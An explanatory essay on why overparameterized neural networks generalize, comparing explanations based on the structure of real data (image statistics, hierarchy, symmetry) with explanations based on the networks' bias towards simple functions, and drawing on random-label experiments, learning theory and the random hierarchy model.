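# Why neural networks generalize: the structure of the world, the learner's bias towards simple functions, and the match between them

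## What has to be explained, and what are the two explanations?

Generalization means making accurate predictions on new examples drawn from the same source as the training examples. A neural network is a function made of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. Most modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than training examples. Statisticians long expected such models to overfit, as a curve with too many free coefficients passes through every data point and swings wildly in between. In 1995, the statistician Leo Breiman included this question in a list of open problems: "Why don't heavily parameterized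 neural networks overfit the data?" (quoted in Zdeborová, *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists*, 2020).

Researchers have given two kinds of answer. The first is that data from the real world have symmetry, locality and hierarchy, and these regularities make the rules behind the data easy to find. The second is that the learner, a neural network, tends to end up with a simple function among all those that fit the training examples.

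### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained the same networks, with the same settings, on images with their true labels and on the same images with random labels. They replaced every training label with one drawn at random, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They used two standard image collections. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Two of the network designs, Inception and AlexNet, are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The others are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The CIFAR10 networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, at least 24 for each training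 image.

The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly.

| Dataset and network | True labels, training images | True labels, test images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| CIFAR10, small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| CIFAR10, MLP with three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
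| CIFAR10, MLP with one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks trained on random labels learned nothing that carried over to new images. Yet they fitted the random labels almost as well as the true ones, and training took only a small constant factor longer. When Zhang and colleagues randomized a fraction of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew. The networks could also fit labels attached to images of pure noise.

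All the figures in the table come from runs without explicit regularization, the usual name for techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Two common ones are weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and data augmentation, which adds cropped or altered copies of the training images. Inception reached 89.05% accuracy on the CIFAR10 test images with both and 85.75% with neither. On ImageNet, removing regularization reduced accuracy much more, from 77.84% to 59.80%, though the lower figure is still hundreds of times better than chance. Regularizers help, but most of the generalization remains without them.

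### Why capacity does not account for it

Classical statistical learning theory studies generalization through the set of functions that a learner can produce, called its model class. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the reasoning carefully. L_S(h) is the share of training examples that a function h gets wrong, and L_D(h) is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. The aim is to guarantee that, with high probability over the draw of the training set, |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ ε for every h in the class at once. The guarantee then covers whichever function training picks, so a low training error is good evidence of a low error on new data.

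Whether a class has this guarantee depends on its capacity, which is its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. For yes-or-no labels, the usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane have VC dimension 3, because they can separate three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot do the same for any four points. The central theorem is that a class has the guarantee for every possible source of data if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The smaller the VC dimension, the fewer examples the guarantee requires.

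Neural networks have far too much capacity for this to help. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n inputs of d numbers each. For the CIFAR10 training set, whose images they cropped to 2,352 numbers, that comes to about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

The random-label result rules out defending the theory by appealing to a network's effective capacity instead of its nominal class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a republication with a survey of later work, define effective capacity informally as the size of the set of functions that training can reach. If gradient descent could reach only a small part of the class, the theory would guarantee a small gap between training error and error on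 new examples, even with random labels. No function can predict random labels better than chance, so the error on new examples is 90%, and a small gap would require a training error of about 90% too, but the measured training error was zero.

Two other classical tools fail on the same evidence. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random plus-or-minus-one labels, which is nearly what the randomization test measures. The test results suggest that its value is close to the maximum, where the bound guarantees nothing. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change the outcome of training. It depends only on the algorithm and has the same value for true and random labels, so it cannot explain why a network generalizes with one and not the other.

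Capacity also leads to the wrong prediction about how model size affects test error. In the classical picture, test error falls as a model class grows, then rises once the class is rich enough to fit noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe later work in which Mikhail Belkin and others kept enlarging their models past the point of perfect fit and found that test error fell again, in some cases below its earlier minimum.

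The theorems are still true, but they don't apply to these networks because they assume a restricted class. A guarantee that covers every conceivable source of data requires finite capacity, but a learner without that guarantee may still do very well on the sources it actually encounters. The random-label results also don't rule out every bound in the classical style. Belkin has remarked that the argument doesn't apply to bounds that depend on the particular data set, although Sterkenburg and colleagues add that such bounds are typically vacuous for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

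### The puzzle in terms of functions

Counting parameters obscures what is strange here, and Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, suggest counting functions instead. Take a training set and a test set, and treat two networks as the same function if they give the same labels on both. With C classes and |T| test examples, there are C^|T| functions that fit the training set perfectly, one for each way of labelling the test set. For CIFAR10 that is 10^10,000 functions. A function picked uniformly from these would label about 10% of the test images correctly, with a more than 99.9% chance of being within one percentage point of that figure. The networks in the table can represent an enormous variety of functions, yet the ones they learned in training score between 50% and 86%. We need to explain why training arrives at one of the rare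 functions that do well on the test set.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one function over another when both fit the training data equally well. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the target value 2. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all fit exactly, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict 1, 2 and 5. Gradient descent that starts from zero always ends at (1, 1), because every step changes both weights by the same amount. This is the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), even though the procedure includes no explicit preference for small weights. Zhang and colleagues showed that gradient descent from zero also finds the smallest-norm solution for linear models in general.

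However, a small norm is a poor indicator of good prediction. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues fitted the labels exactly with a kernel method, a learner that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Passing the images through a wavelet filter beforehand raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%.

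A more general way to describe a neural network's bias starts with the parameter–function map, which takes each setting of the parameters to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others, just as six of the 36 equally likely rolls of two dice give a seven and only one gives a two. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes f. If we kept drawing parameters at random and kept only the draws that fit the training set, each function that fits would turn up in proportion to its P(f). Real networks are trained by gradient descent instead, and how closely its results match those of random sampling is an empirical question.

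### Simple and complex functions

To claim that the prior favours simple functions, one needs a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Compare two strings of sixteen bits:

- 0101010101010101
- 0110100010111100

The first string is 01 repeated eight times, and a program to print a million bits of the same pattern would be hardly any longer. The second has no evident pattern, and the obvious program contains the whole string. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so experimenters use stand-ins based on data compression, such as Lempel–Ziv complexity. To compute it, you cut the string from left to right into pieces, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier, and count the pieces. The first string splits into 0, 1 and the whole remainder, which is a copy of what came before, so its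 count is three. The second splits into 0, 1, 10, 100, 0101, 1110 and a final 0, so its count is seven.

The measure also applies to functions if they are written as strings. Mingard and colleagues work mainly with Boolean functions of seven bits, which assign a 0 or a 1 to each of 128 possible inputs. They list the 128 outputs in a fixed order and take the complexity of the resulting string as the complexity of the function. Few functions are simple, because there are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand therefore has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

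The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts all complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can matter for short strings. Sterkenburg and colleagues go further and argue that whether an individual function is simple always depends on the encoding, because one can choose an encoding that makes any given hypothesis short. A claim that networks favour simple functions is therefore always relative to a particular measure of simplicity.

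### The two accounts

The explanation from the structure of the world rests on an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues changed only the data. The architecture, the number of parameters and the training procedure stayed the same, but the network no longer generalized, so what the network contributes cannot explain the difference. Guarantees in classical theory must hold for every possible source of data, whereas photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays, and the rules that label them are regular enough for a learner to recover from few examples. The philosophers Batterman and Woodward, whose work Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, trace the whole puzzle to the theory's lack of assumptions about data, and point to the particular correlations and scaling laws that natural images obey. Quite different learners also generalize on the same data, as the kernel method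 did on MNIST, which suggests looking for the cause in the data they share.

The explanation from the network starts from the number of functions that fit the training data. Even an orderly training set is compatible with every possible labelling of the test images, so a learner without any bias would score no better than chance on them. The learner has to favour some of these functions over others. Networks generalize without explicit regularizers, which leaves the parameter–function map and the training procedure as possible sources of this bias. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) gives a general reason to expect a bias in the map. It shows that, for a broad family of maps, a randomly chosen input yields an output x with probability at most about 2^(−aK(x)−b), where K is approximate Kolmogorov complexity and a and b are constants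 of the map. A milder preference for simple functions would be outweighed by the number of complex ones, since there are about 2^80 times as many functions of complexity 100 as of complexity 20. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) concludes that for Boolean functions the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions with complexity.

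### Data, architecture and algorithm

Few researchers hold either account in so pure a form. Mingard and colleagues attribute the success of networks to an interplay between the architecture (the number, width and type of the layers, and the non-linear function between them), the algorithm that sets the weights, and the structure of the data, a division they take from Zdeborová. *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (2023), a physics paper, lists the same three candidate causes.

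Zdeborová argues that a theory must account for the architecture, the algorithm and the data. Architecture matters because networks with many layers clearly outperform shallow ones. The algorithm matters because it has to find good weights efficiently. The data matters because even simple networks are computationally prohibitive to train on worst-case data, so real data must have some property that makes learning tractable. She adds that the three depend on one another, since engineers choose architectures that represent the structure of the data in a way the algorithm can learn. For example, the designers of convolutional networks knew that a cat is a cat wherever it sits in the picture, and they built that knowledge into the filters. Part of what looks like the network's own bias is therefore knowledge about images that its designers put there.

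In these terms, the explanation from the world concerns the data, and the explanation from the network concerns the architecture and the algorithm. The prior P(f) comes from the architecture and the distribution of initial weights, while gradient descent's bias towards small-norm solutions comes from the algorithm. The random-label experiment changes the data and keeps the architecture and algorithm fixed. Showing what the network contributes requires changing its bias while keeping the data fixed, which is harder.

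Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why overparameterized networks generalize at all from the question of why one network generalizes better than another. On CIFAR10, the first question is why an MLP reaches about 50% accuracy when guessing would give 10%, and the second is why Inception does better than that MLP, at 86%. Ard Louis, a co-author, writes in a commentary for the University of Oxford that a general bias towards simplicity is too broad to fully explain the second gap. He suggests that many of the additional biases come from building the symmetries of the data into the network.

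## What structure do real data have, and how does it make learning easier?

To explain generalization by the structure of data, we have to name a regularity in real data and show how it reduces the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose we know only that the target function, the true rule that assigns labels to inputs, varies smoothly, so our best guess for a new input is the label of the nearest training example. With P examples, the distance to the nearest one shrinks only as P^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the input space. Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) gives the full ImageNet collection roughly 10 million images and an effective dimension of about 50. At 50 dimensions, halving the distance takes about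 10^15 times as many images. Networks learn to classify ImageNet anyway, so the rule behind its labels must be far more structured than smoothness alone implies.

### Simple laws and small networks

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, look for this structure in physics. A greyscale photograph of a million pixels, each with 256 possible values, can take 256^1,000,000 forms, and an arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate probability for each one. Networks do the task with thousands or millions of parameters. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick propose that this is possible because the processes that generate data tend to have simple formulas. In physics, the logarithm of a state's probability is usually a polynomial of degree two to four. Locality removes most of its terms, because each variable interacts directly only with its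 neighbours, and symmetry makes many of the remaining coefficients equal. Networks can compute such polynomials with few units, since four hidden units are enough to multiply two numbers to any accuracy. This argument concerns how few parameters a network needs, not how few examples. The paper treats learnability as a separate question and does not address it.

Batterman and Woodward, in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, find this argument somewhat compelling but far from complete. It explains why a small network could recognize a dog, but not how training arrives at weights that let it do so. They look for the rest of the explanation in measurable statistics of photographs.

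### The statistics of photographs

In the 1990s, the physicists Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in Hacklebarney State Park, New Jersey. Each image measured 256 by 256 pixels and covered 15 degrees of the visual field, and the data were the logarithms of the pixels' brightness. Any such image is a sum of waves of light and dark, some broad and some fine. The power spectrum S(k) gives the strength of the waves with spatial frequency k, the number of cycles per degree. Ruderman and Bialek found that

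S(k) = A / k^(2−η), with η = 0.19,

where A reflects the overall contrast. Each doubling of the frequency cuts the power by a factor of about 3.5, so most of the variation in a photograph is broad. An image of pure noise has the same power at every frequency.

A power law has no characteristic scale, and Ruderman and Bialek confirmed directly that images have none. They averaged the pixels in blocks of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and so on up to 32 by 32, and rescaled the contrast each time. The distributions of contrast all fell on the same curve, which was not a Gaussian bell curve. Other groups found the same power law in photographs of quite different environments. Ruderman also tested it by turning every pixel black or white, depending on whether the logarithm of its value was above zero. This discards nearly all the brightness information, yet η only moved from 0.19 to 0.20. The pattern probably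 survives only if similar brightness values stay similar, since reassigning the values at random would destroy it.

Ruderman explained the law with a model of how pictures come about. Imagine dropping cardboard cut-outs onto a plane, one after another, each with a random position, shape, size and shade of grey. Later cut-outs hide parts of earlier ones. Two pixels at distance x have correlated brightness only if they show the same cut-out, so their correlation is C(x) = C₀·P_same(x), where C₀ is a constant and P_same(x) is the probability that they do. To find this probability, look down through the pile from the top until you reach a cut-out that covers at least one of the two pixels. If it covers both, they show the same object, and if it covers only one, they show different objects. Therefore

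P_same(x) = p₂(x) / (p₁(x) + p₂(x)),

where p₁ is the probability that a cut-out covers exactly one of the pixels and p₂ the probability that it covers both. When the apparent sizes of the objects follow a power law, P_same does too, and so does the spectrum.

An object's apparent size depends on its real size and its distance from the camera. In this model, the statistics of photographs come from a world of cohesive objects of many sizes, at many distances, that hide one another. Earlier researchers had attributed these statistics to the sharp edges in images, each of which has a 1/k² spectrum. Ruderman's calculation shows that the statistics depend instead on how often a boundary falls between two pixels a given distance apart.

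The image datasets used to train networks have similar regularities. Batterman and Woodward describe how Levi and Oz measured the share of variation along each independent direction in pixel space for MNIST, CIFAR10, ImageNet and a collection of fashion images. About ten directions account for a large share, and the shares of the next ones decline as a power of their rank, with much the same exponent in every dataset. Uncorrelated Gaussian data do not show this decline.

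All of these are statistics of pairs of pixels, and since very different collections of images share them, they can't distinguish a dog from a cat. Batterman and Woodward argue that classification depends on higher-order correlations, which involve three or more pixels at once. With Stephan Wojtowytsch, they turned the MNIST digits black and white and calculated, for each digit, how often two pixels separated by a given shift are both white. Then they added a third pixel at a fixed offset. Plots of the three-pixel results begin to separate sevens from fours. This shows that higher-order correlations contain information about the class, at least for simple shapes, but not that networks use it.

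Refinetti and colleagues ran experiments that Batterman and Woodward cite as evidence that networks learn lower-order statistics first. In one, they trained a single artificial neuron to separate points in two rectangles. Its dividing line first followed the difference between the average positions of the two classes, then adjusted to their variances and covariances, and finally to fourth-order statistics, coming closer to the ideal line each time. They also trained full networks on artificial copies of CIFAR10 that match the statistics of the real images only up to a certain order. Batterman and Woodward call those results "somewhat preliminary", and a single neuron is much simpler than an image classifier.

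Image statistics also can't explain generalization on their own. When Zhang and colleagues randomized the labels, the photographs kept their power spectra and higher-order correlations, but test accuracy fell to chance. Generalization requires structure in the relationship between images and labels. Research on image statistics doesn't predict how many examples a network needs, either. Both gaps are easier to address with an artificial task, where the experimenter decides how inputs and labels are related.

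### A model of hierarchy

Cagnetta and colleagues constructed such a task, the random hierarchy model. It imitates the way a picture contains a face, a body and a background, the face contains eyes, a nose and a mouth, and each of these is made of edges. The model uses abstract symbols instead, and generates an input by starting from its label:

1. Each class label can expand into any of m different strings of s symbols.
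2. Each of those symbols can expand into any of m strings of s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels.
3. The bottom row, which has d = s^L symbols, is the input.

The m strings that come from the same symbol are synonyms. No string comes from two different symbols, so the input always determines the label. The experimenter draws the expansion rules at random once and keeps them fixed. The network receives only bottom rows and their labels, never the rules or the levels in between.

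One setting that Cagnetta and colleagues used has eight classes, three levels and eight symbols at each level. Each class, and each symbol above the lowest level, has eight synonyms, which are strings of two symbols from the level below. An input therefore has 2³ = 8 symbols. Generating one takes seven choices among eight synonyms: one for the label, two at the next level and four at the last. Each class has 8^7, or about 2.1 million, possible inputs, and the whole task has 16.8 million.

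They then trained networks with more layers than the hierarchy has levels, and measured the number of examples P* at which the test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. The result was

P* ≃ n_c·m^L,

where n_c is the number of classes. In the example this gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, or about one in every 4,000 possible inputs. A fourth level would increase the number of possible inputs to about 3 × 10^14 but P* only to about 33,000. In terms of the input length, P* grows as a power of d, whereas the number of possible inputs grows exponentially. Both convolutional networks and MLPs showed this behaviour. An MLP has no built-in notion of which symbols are neighbours, so it must have picked up the grouping from the data. Networks with only two layers needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of possible inputs.

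The formula comes from comparing signal with noise. Suppose we count how often each pair of symbols appears at a certain position in the inputs of each class. Synonymous pairs always appear equally often, because the process picks among them at random, while other pairs usually have different frequencies. Someone who knew these frequencies could therefore identify the synonymous pairs, replace each pair with a single higher-level symbol, and repeat the procedure on an input half as long.

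The differences in frequency are small, however, and a small sample hides them. For a given class, L choices among m synonyms lead to a particular position, so there are m^L routes. These are spread over m·v possible pairs, where v is the number of symbols at each level, so each pair lies on about m^L/(mv) routes. The signal is the random variation in this number, which has a relative size of about (m^L/(mv))^(−1/2). In a training set of P examples, each pair appears at the position about P/(n_c·m·v) times in each class, so sampling produces noise of relative size (P/(n_c·m·v))^(−1/2). The signal and noise are equal when P = n_c·m^L. In the example, each pair then lies on about 8 routes and appears at the position about 8 times in each class.

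Trained networks seem to work this way. Cagnetta and colleagues swapped parts of an input for their synonyms and measured how much the activity in each layer changed, relative to the change between unrelated inputs. This sensitivity dropped at the same training set size as the test error, and from the second layer onwards the activity was insensitive to swaps of the lowest-level synonyms. For a simplified network that reads a single pair, they also proved that one step of gradient descent produces this insensitivity once P is large enough.

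Hierarchy alone does not make a task easy to learn. In another version of the task, Cagnetta and colleagues kept the levels and synonyms but chose the rules so that every low-level string was equally common in every class. Deep convolutional networks whose structure matched the hierarchy then did barely better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The networks succeed on the original task because its random rules make small parts of the input weakly correlated with the label.

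Later work treats the formula as well supported but not fully proved. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) describes the contrast between deep and shallow networks as a conjecture based on numerical results and heuristic arguments, and adds that hierarchical functions can be hard even for deep networks unless a further condition holds. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) notes that CLAPP, a network that learns without passing error signals backward through its layers, also needed about m^L examples, which suggests that the number needed depends on the task rather than on the standard training method. Hierarchy also helps when the task is prediction instead of classification. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), Cagnetta and Wyart found that networks predicting the last symbol of a sequence learned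 the hidden hierarchy from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the sequence's length.

It is harder to say how closely real data resemble the model. For CIFAR10, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, which gives a P* between about 1,000 and 30,000 images, comparable with what modern networks need. The assumed values are plausible guesses, not measurements of photographs, and the range of P* is so wide that the agreement is only weak evidence that photographs resemble the model.

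### Functions made of small parts

Tomaso Poggio, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at MIT, has proposed a more general version of this idea, called compositional sparsity. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) defines a function of d variables as compositionally sparse if it can be built from a number of smaller functions that grows at most polynomially with d, each depending on at most a small, constant number of variables. Finding the largest of 1,000 numbers is an example, since it takes only 999 comparisons between two numbers.

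The same paper proves a conjecture by Poggio and Maia Fraser that every efficiently computable function has this property. The proof translates an efficient program into a circuit with polynomially many gates, each with only a few inputs. If the rules behind real data are efficiently computable, then they too consist of small parts. Deep networks can represent such functions with exponentially fewer parameters than shallow ones, and in principle can then learn them from a number of examples polynomial in d.

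The theorem excludes very little, because the definition it relies on admits almost anything that one can calculate. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) offers a counterexample, the path of a mass pulled by the gravity of several others, which doesn't reduce to a few functions that each take a few inputs. The counterexample probably fails, but only because the definition is so broad. It allows many functions, and a computer can simulate the motion over a fixed period by adding and multiplying two numbers at a time.

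Compositional sparsity doesn't guarantee that a network can learn a function. The parity function, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its d input bits are 1, is compositionally sparse because a chain of d − 1 two-input gates can compute it. But gradient-based methods can't learn it efficiently. Parity is the simplest case of the version of the random hierarchy model that deep networks failed to learn.

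Poggio (2026), in *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, a draft written with the help of Gemini and ChatGPT, adds a second principle, genericity, that addresses this problem. He derives it from the idea that nature has no preferred origin for its coordinates. The product x₁x₂x₃ contains no simpler terms for training to start from. If we shift the origin, it becomes (x₁ + a)(x₂ + a)(x₃ + a), whose expansion includes terms in single variables, such as a²x₁, which gradient descent can detect first. On this view, targets like parity are exceptions that a small shift would remove. Poggio presents both principles as logical consequences of computation and physics, but the second depends on an assumption about which targets occur in nature, as the world-based account always does.

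### Savings from symmetry

The effect of symmetry is easier to calculate exactly. A symmetry of a task is a transformation of the input that leaves the correct answer unchanged, and the set of all such transformations is a group, written G. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, study a kernel method whose measure of similarity doesn't change when either input undergoes a transformation in G. With n noisy examples, the error beyond the unavoidable noise is proportional to

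(σ²·vol(M/G) / n)^(s/(s + d/2)).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, s measures how smooth the target is, and M is the space of inputs. M/G is that space after merging inputs that differ only by a symmetry, with volume vol(M/G) and dimension d. For a finite group, merging divides the volume by |G|, the number of transformations. This has the same effect on the formula as multiplying n by |G|, so each example is as useful as |G| examples would be without the symmetry. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no method can improve on this rate.

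Suppose that each input is a set of five angles and the target is how widely they are spread. The order of the angles doesn't affect the target, and there are 5! = 120 ways to order them. A learner with this symmetry built in therefore learns as much from 1,000 examples as a learner without it does from 120,000. With d = 5 and s = 5, the exponent is 2/3, so the symmetry lowers the error on 1,000 examples by a factor of 120^(2/3), or about 24. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, there are 1,024 possible shifts if whatever leaves the frame on one side reappears on the other, which doesn't happen in real photographs.

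Continuous symmetries such as rotation have infinitely many members, and they reduce the dimension d instead. A cloud of m points in space has 3m coordinates, but if the answer doesn't depend on the cloud's position or orientation, the dimension falls to 3m − 6. If the order of the points doesn't matter either, that gives a further factor of m!, the number of ways to order them.

These savings don't remove the curse of dimensionality. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, showed that if the target is only guaranteed to be Lipschitz, meaning that it doesn't change too abruptly, the error still shrinks as n^(−2/(d+1)), whether or not the target is symmetric. With d = 51, a group of 1,024 transformations would cut the error by only about 23%. The full |G|-fold saving also appears only when the training set is large.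 Symmetry helps most when the target is already smooth or has few dimensions, so it can explain only part of the success of networks on images.

### Chollet's position

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library, writes in the *Fundamentals of ML* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* that generalization has "rather little to do with deep learning models themselves" and depends mostly on how information in the world is organized. He repeats the random-label experiment on MNIST and reasons that if a network can fit anything, its ability to generalize must come from the data.

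Chollet's explanation is the manifold hypothesis, that natural data lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible inputs. There are 256^784 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, but few of them look like digits, and one can morph any digit into another through a series of images that still look like digits. A network that fits this surface can handle a new digit by interpolating between the examples it has seen. He therefore recommends more and better training data as the best way to improve a model.

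The manifold hypothesis has trouble explaining why deep networks in particular succeed. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that ordinary kernel methods can also exploit a low-dimensional surface and a smooth target, yet deep networks do much better on many datasets. An effective dimension of 50 is also far too high to cover densely with examples. Deep networks even learned the task in some settings of the random hierarchy model where the inputs fill the whole space and changing one symbol can change the label, so there is neither a low-dimensional surface nor a smooth target.

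Chollet also expects a network to memorize its training data and stop generalizing if it trains long enough, so he looks for the best fit partway through training. But the Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained without regularization fitted every CIFAR10 training image and still generalized well.

Chollet added 784 random numbers to each MNIST image in one copy of the dataset and 784 zeros to each image in another. Both copies contain the same information about the digits, but a small network scored about one percentage point lower with the random numbers. Chollet presents this as a lesson about noisy data, but the result depends equally on the network, since a learner with a strong enough bias towards ignoring irrelevant inputs would have lost no accuracy.

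### Which learner each result assumes

None of these results would hold for every possible learner. We should expect this from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learners do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible target. The cleanest comparison comes from Bietti and colleagues, who studied two kernel methods on the same symmetric target, one with the symmetry built into its measure of similarity and one without. Both can approximate the target equally well, but the ordinary method needs up to |G| times as many examples, so the target's symmetry helps only the learner designed for it.

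The formula n_c·m^L for the random hierarchy model likewise applies only to deep networks that develop new internal features as they learn. Researchers can scale a very wide network so that its weights barely change during training. In this lazy regime, the network behaves like a kernel method. Cagnetta and colleagues found that lazy networks faced the curse of dimensionality on the hierarchical task, even when their layers matched its levels exactly. A method that explicitly groups strings with similar statistics could identify the synonyms from fewer examples than the formula gives, about √n_c·m^L. For the eight-class task, that is about 1,450 instead of 4,096.

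Compositional sparsity helps learners that have enough layers to mirror how a function breaks into parts. Poggio and Fraser's claim about escaping the curse of dimensionality applies to deep networks that are themselves sparse. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick show only that suitable weights exist, so their argument doesn't involve learning. Despite his conclusion, Chollet gives the learner a role, saying that networks suit natural data because they compute smooth functions, gradient descent fits them gradually, and engineers give them architectures that reflect the data's organization.

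Stochastic gradient descent tends to select functions with a small norm, which are relatively smooth. Photographs are smooth in a related sense, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. Batterman and Woodward conjecture that a bias towards small norms generalizes well on images because of this smoothness. If so, networks trained in this way should do worse on data that vary abruptly, and Batterman and Woodward cite evidence that they do.

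## Do neural networks prefer simple functions before they see any data?

A network's preference for simple functions could come from its design, which fixes the map from parameters to functions, or from its training. To separate the two, researchers draw a network's parameters at random and record which function the untrained network computes.

You can count the functions by hand for a single unit with two binary inputs. The unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. Each of w₁, w₂ and c is −1, 0 or 1, which gives 27 settings. Two of the 16 functions of two bits are constant, so a function picked uniformly from the 16 would be constant one time in eight. Picking a setting uniformly gives a constant function much more often, in 16 of the 27 cases, or 59%. Another eleven functions come up once each, and three never come up, including XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly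 one input is 1. Constant functions are common partly because the sum can exceed zero when c = −1 only if w₁ = w₂ = 1, so the other eight settings with that c always output 0.

### Where the simplicity bound comes from

The bound that Dingle and colleagues derived, P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK(x)−b), extends this idea to a broad family of maps by adapting an older result about computers. If we feed random bits to a general-purpose computer as a program, the probability of getting a particular program of length l is 2^(−l), so an output whose shortest program has K bits appears with probability at least 2^(−K). Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s that the true probability exceeds this by at most a constant factor.

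Most maps in science are not general-purpose computers, and for these Dingle and colleagues kept only the upper limit. Their argument turns an output's probability into a description of that output:

1. Run the map on every input and list the outputs with their probabilities. The list may be enormous, but if the map is simple, a short program can produce it.
2. Give each output a codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable outputs. A standard coding method gives output x a codeword of about 1 − log₂P(x) bits.
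3. The short program and the codeword together identify x, so K(x) can't be much larger than −log₂P(x).

An output with a probability of one in 1,000 can therefore be described in about 11 bits plus the length of the short program. Any output that comes up often must be simple, because its high probability gives it a short codeword. The constants a and b account for the length of the program and the error from replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a compression measure.

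Dingle and colleagues tested the bound on the folding of RNA, a molecule whose sequences use four letters. Strands of 55 letters have about 10^33 possible sequences but only about 10^13 shapes, and fewer than 0.1% of the shapes account for half of the sequences. The constant a was 0.32, so the upper limit on a shape's probability falls by a factor of 2^16, or about 65,000, when its complexity rises by 50 units. The bound also worked for a model of the daily biological clock, a financial trading model and a model of plant growth.

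The bound requires a simple, non-linear map with a large number of outputs and many more inputs than outputs. The map also must not produce mostly pseudorandom outputs. The digits of π, for example, come from a short program, but their measured complexity is high because compression software finds no pattern in them.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that neural networks meet these conditions. For a network, the map takes parameters as input and outputs a function. A short procedure computes the map by putting the parameters in their places in the network and evaluating the network on every possible input. The length of this procedure grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of input bits, whereas a typical Boolean function takes 2^n bits to write down. Valle Pérez and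 colleagues describe the condition about pseudorandom outputs as perhaps the least understood.

### Why it is only an upper limit

The bound keeps complex outputs from being common, but simple outputs can still be rare. XOR has a very short description, yet the unit in the example above never computes it. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats a large number of simple but improbable outputs as a characteristic sign of simplicity bias.

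According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, the further an output's probability falls below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it. Few inputs are simple, so outputs far below the bound have little total probability. Although most possible outputs lie far below the bound, randomly chosen inputs mostly produce outputs close to it on a logarithmic scale.

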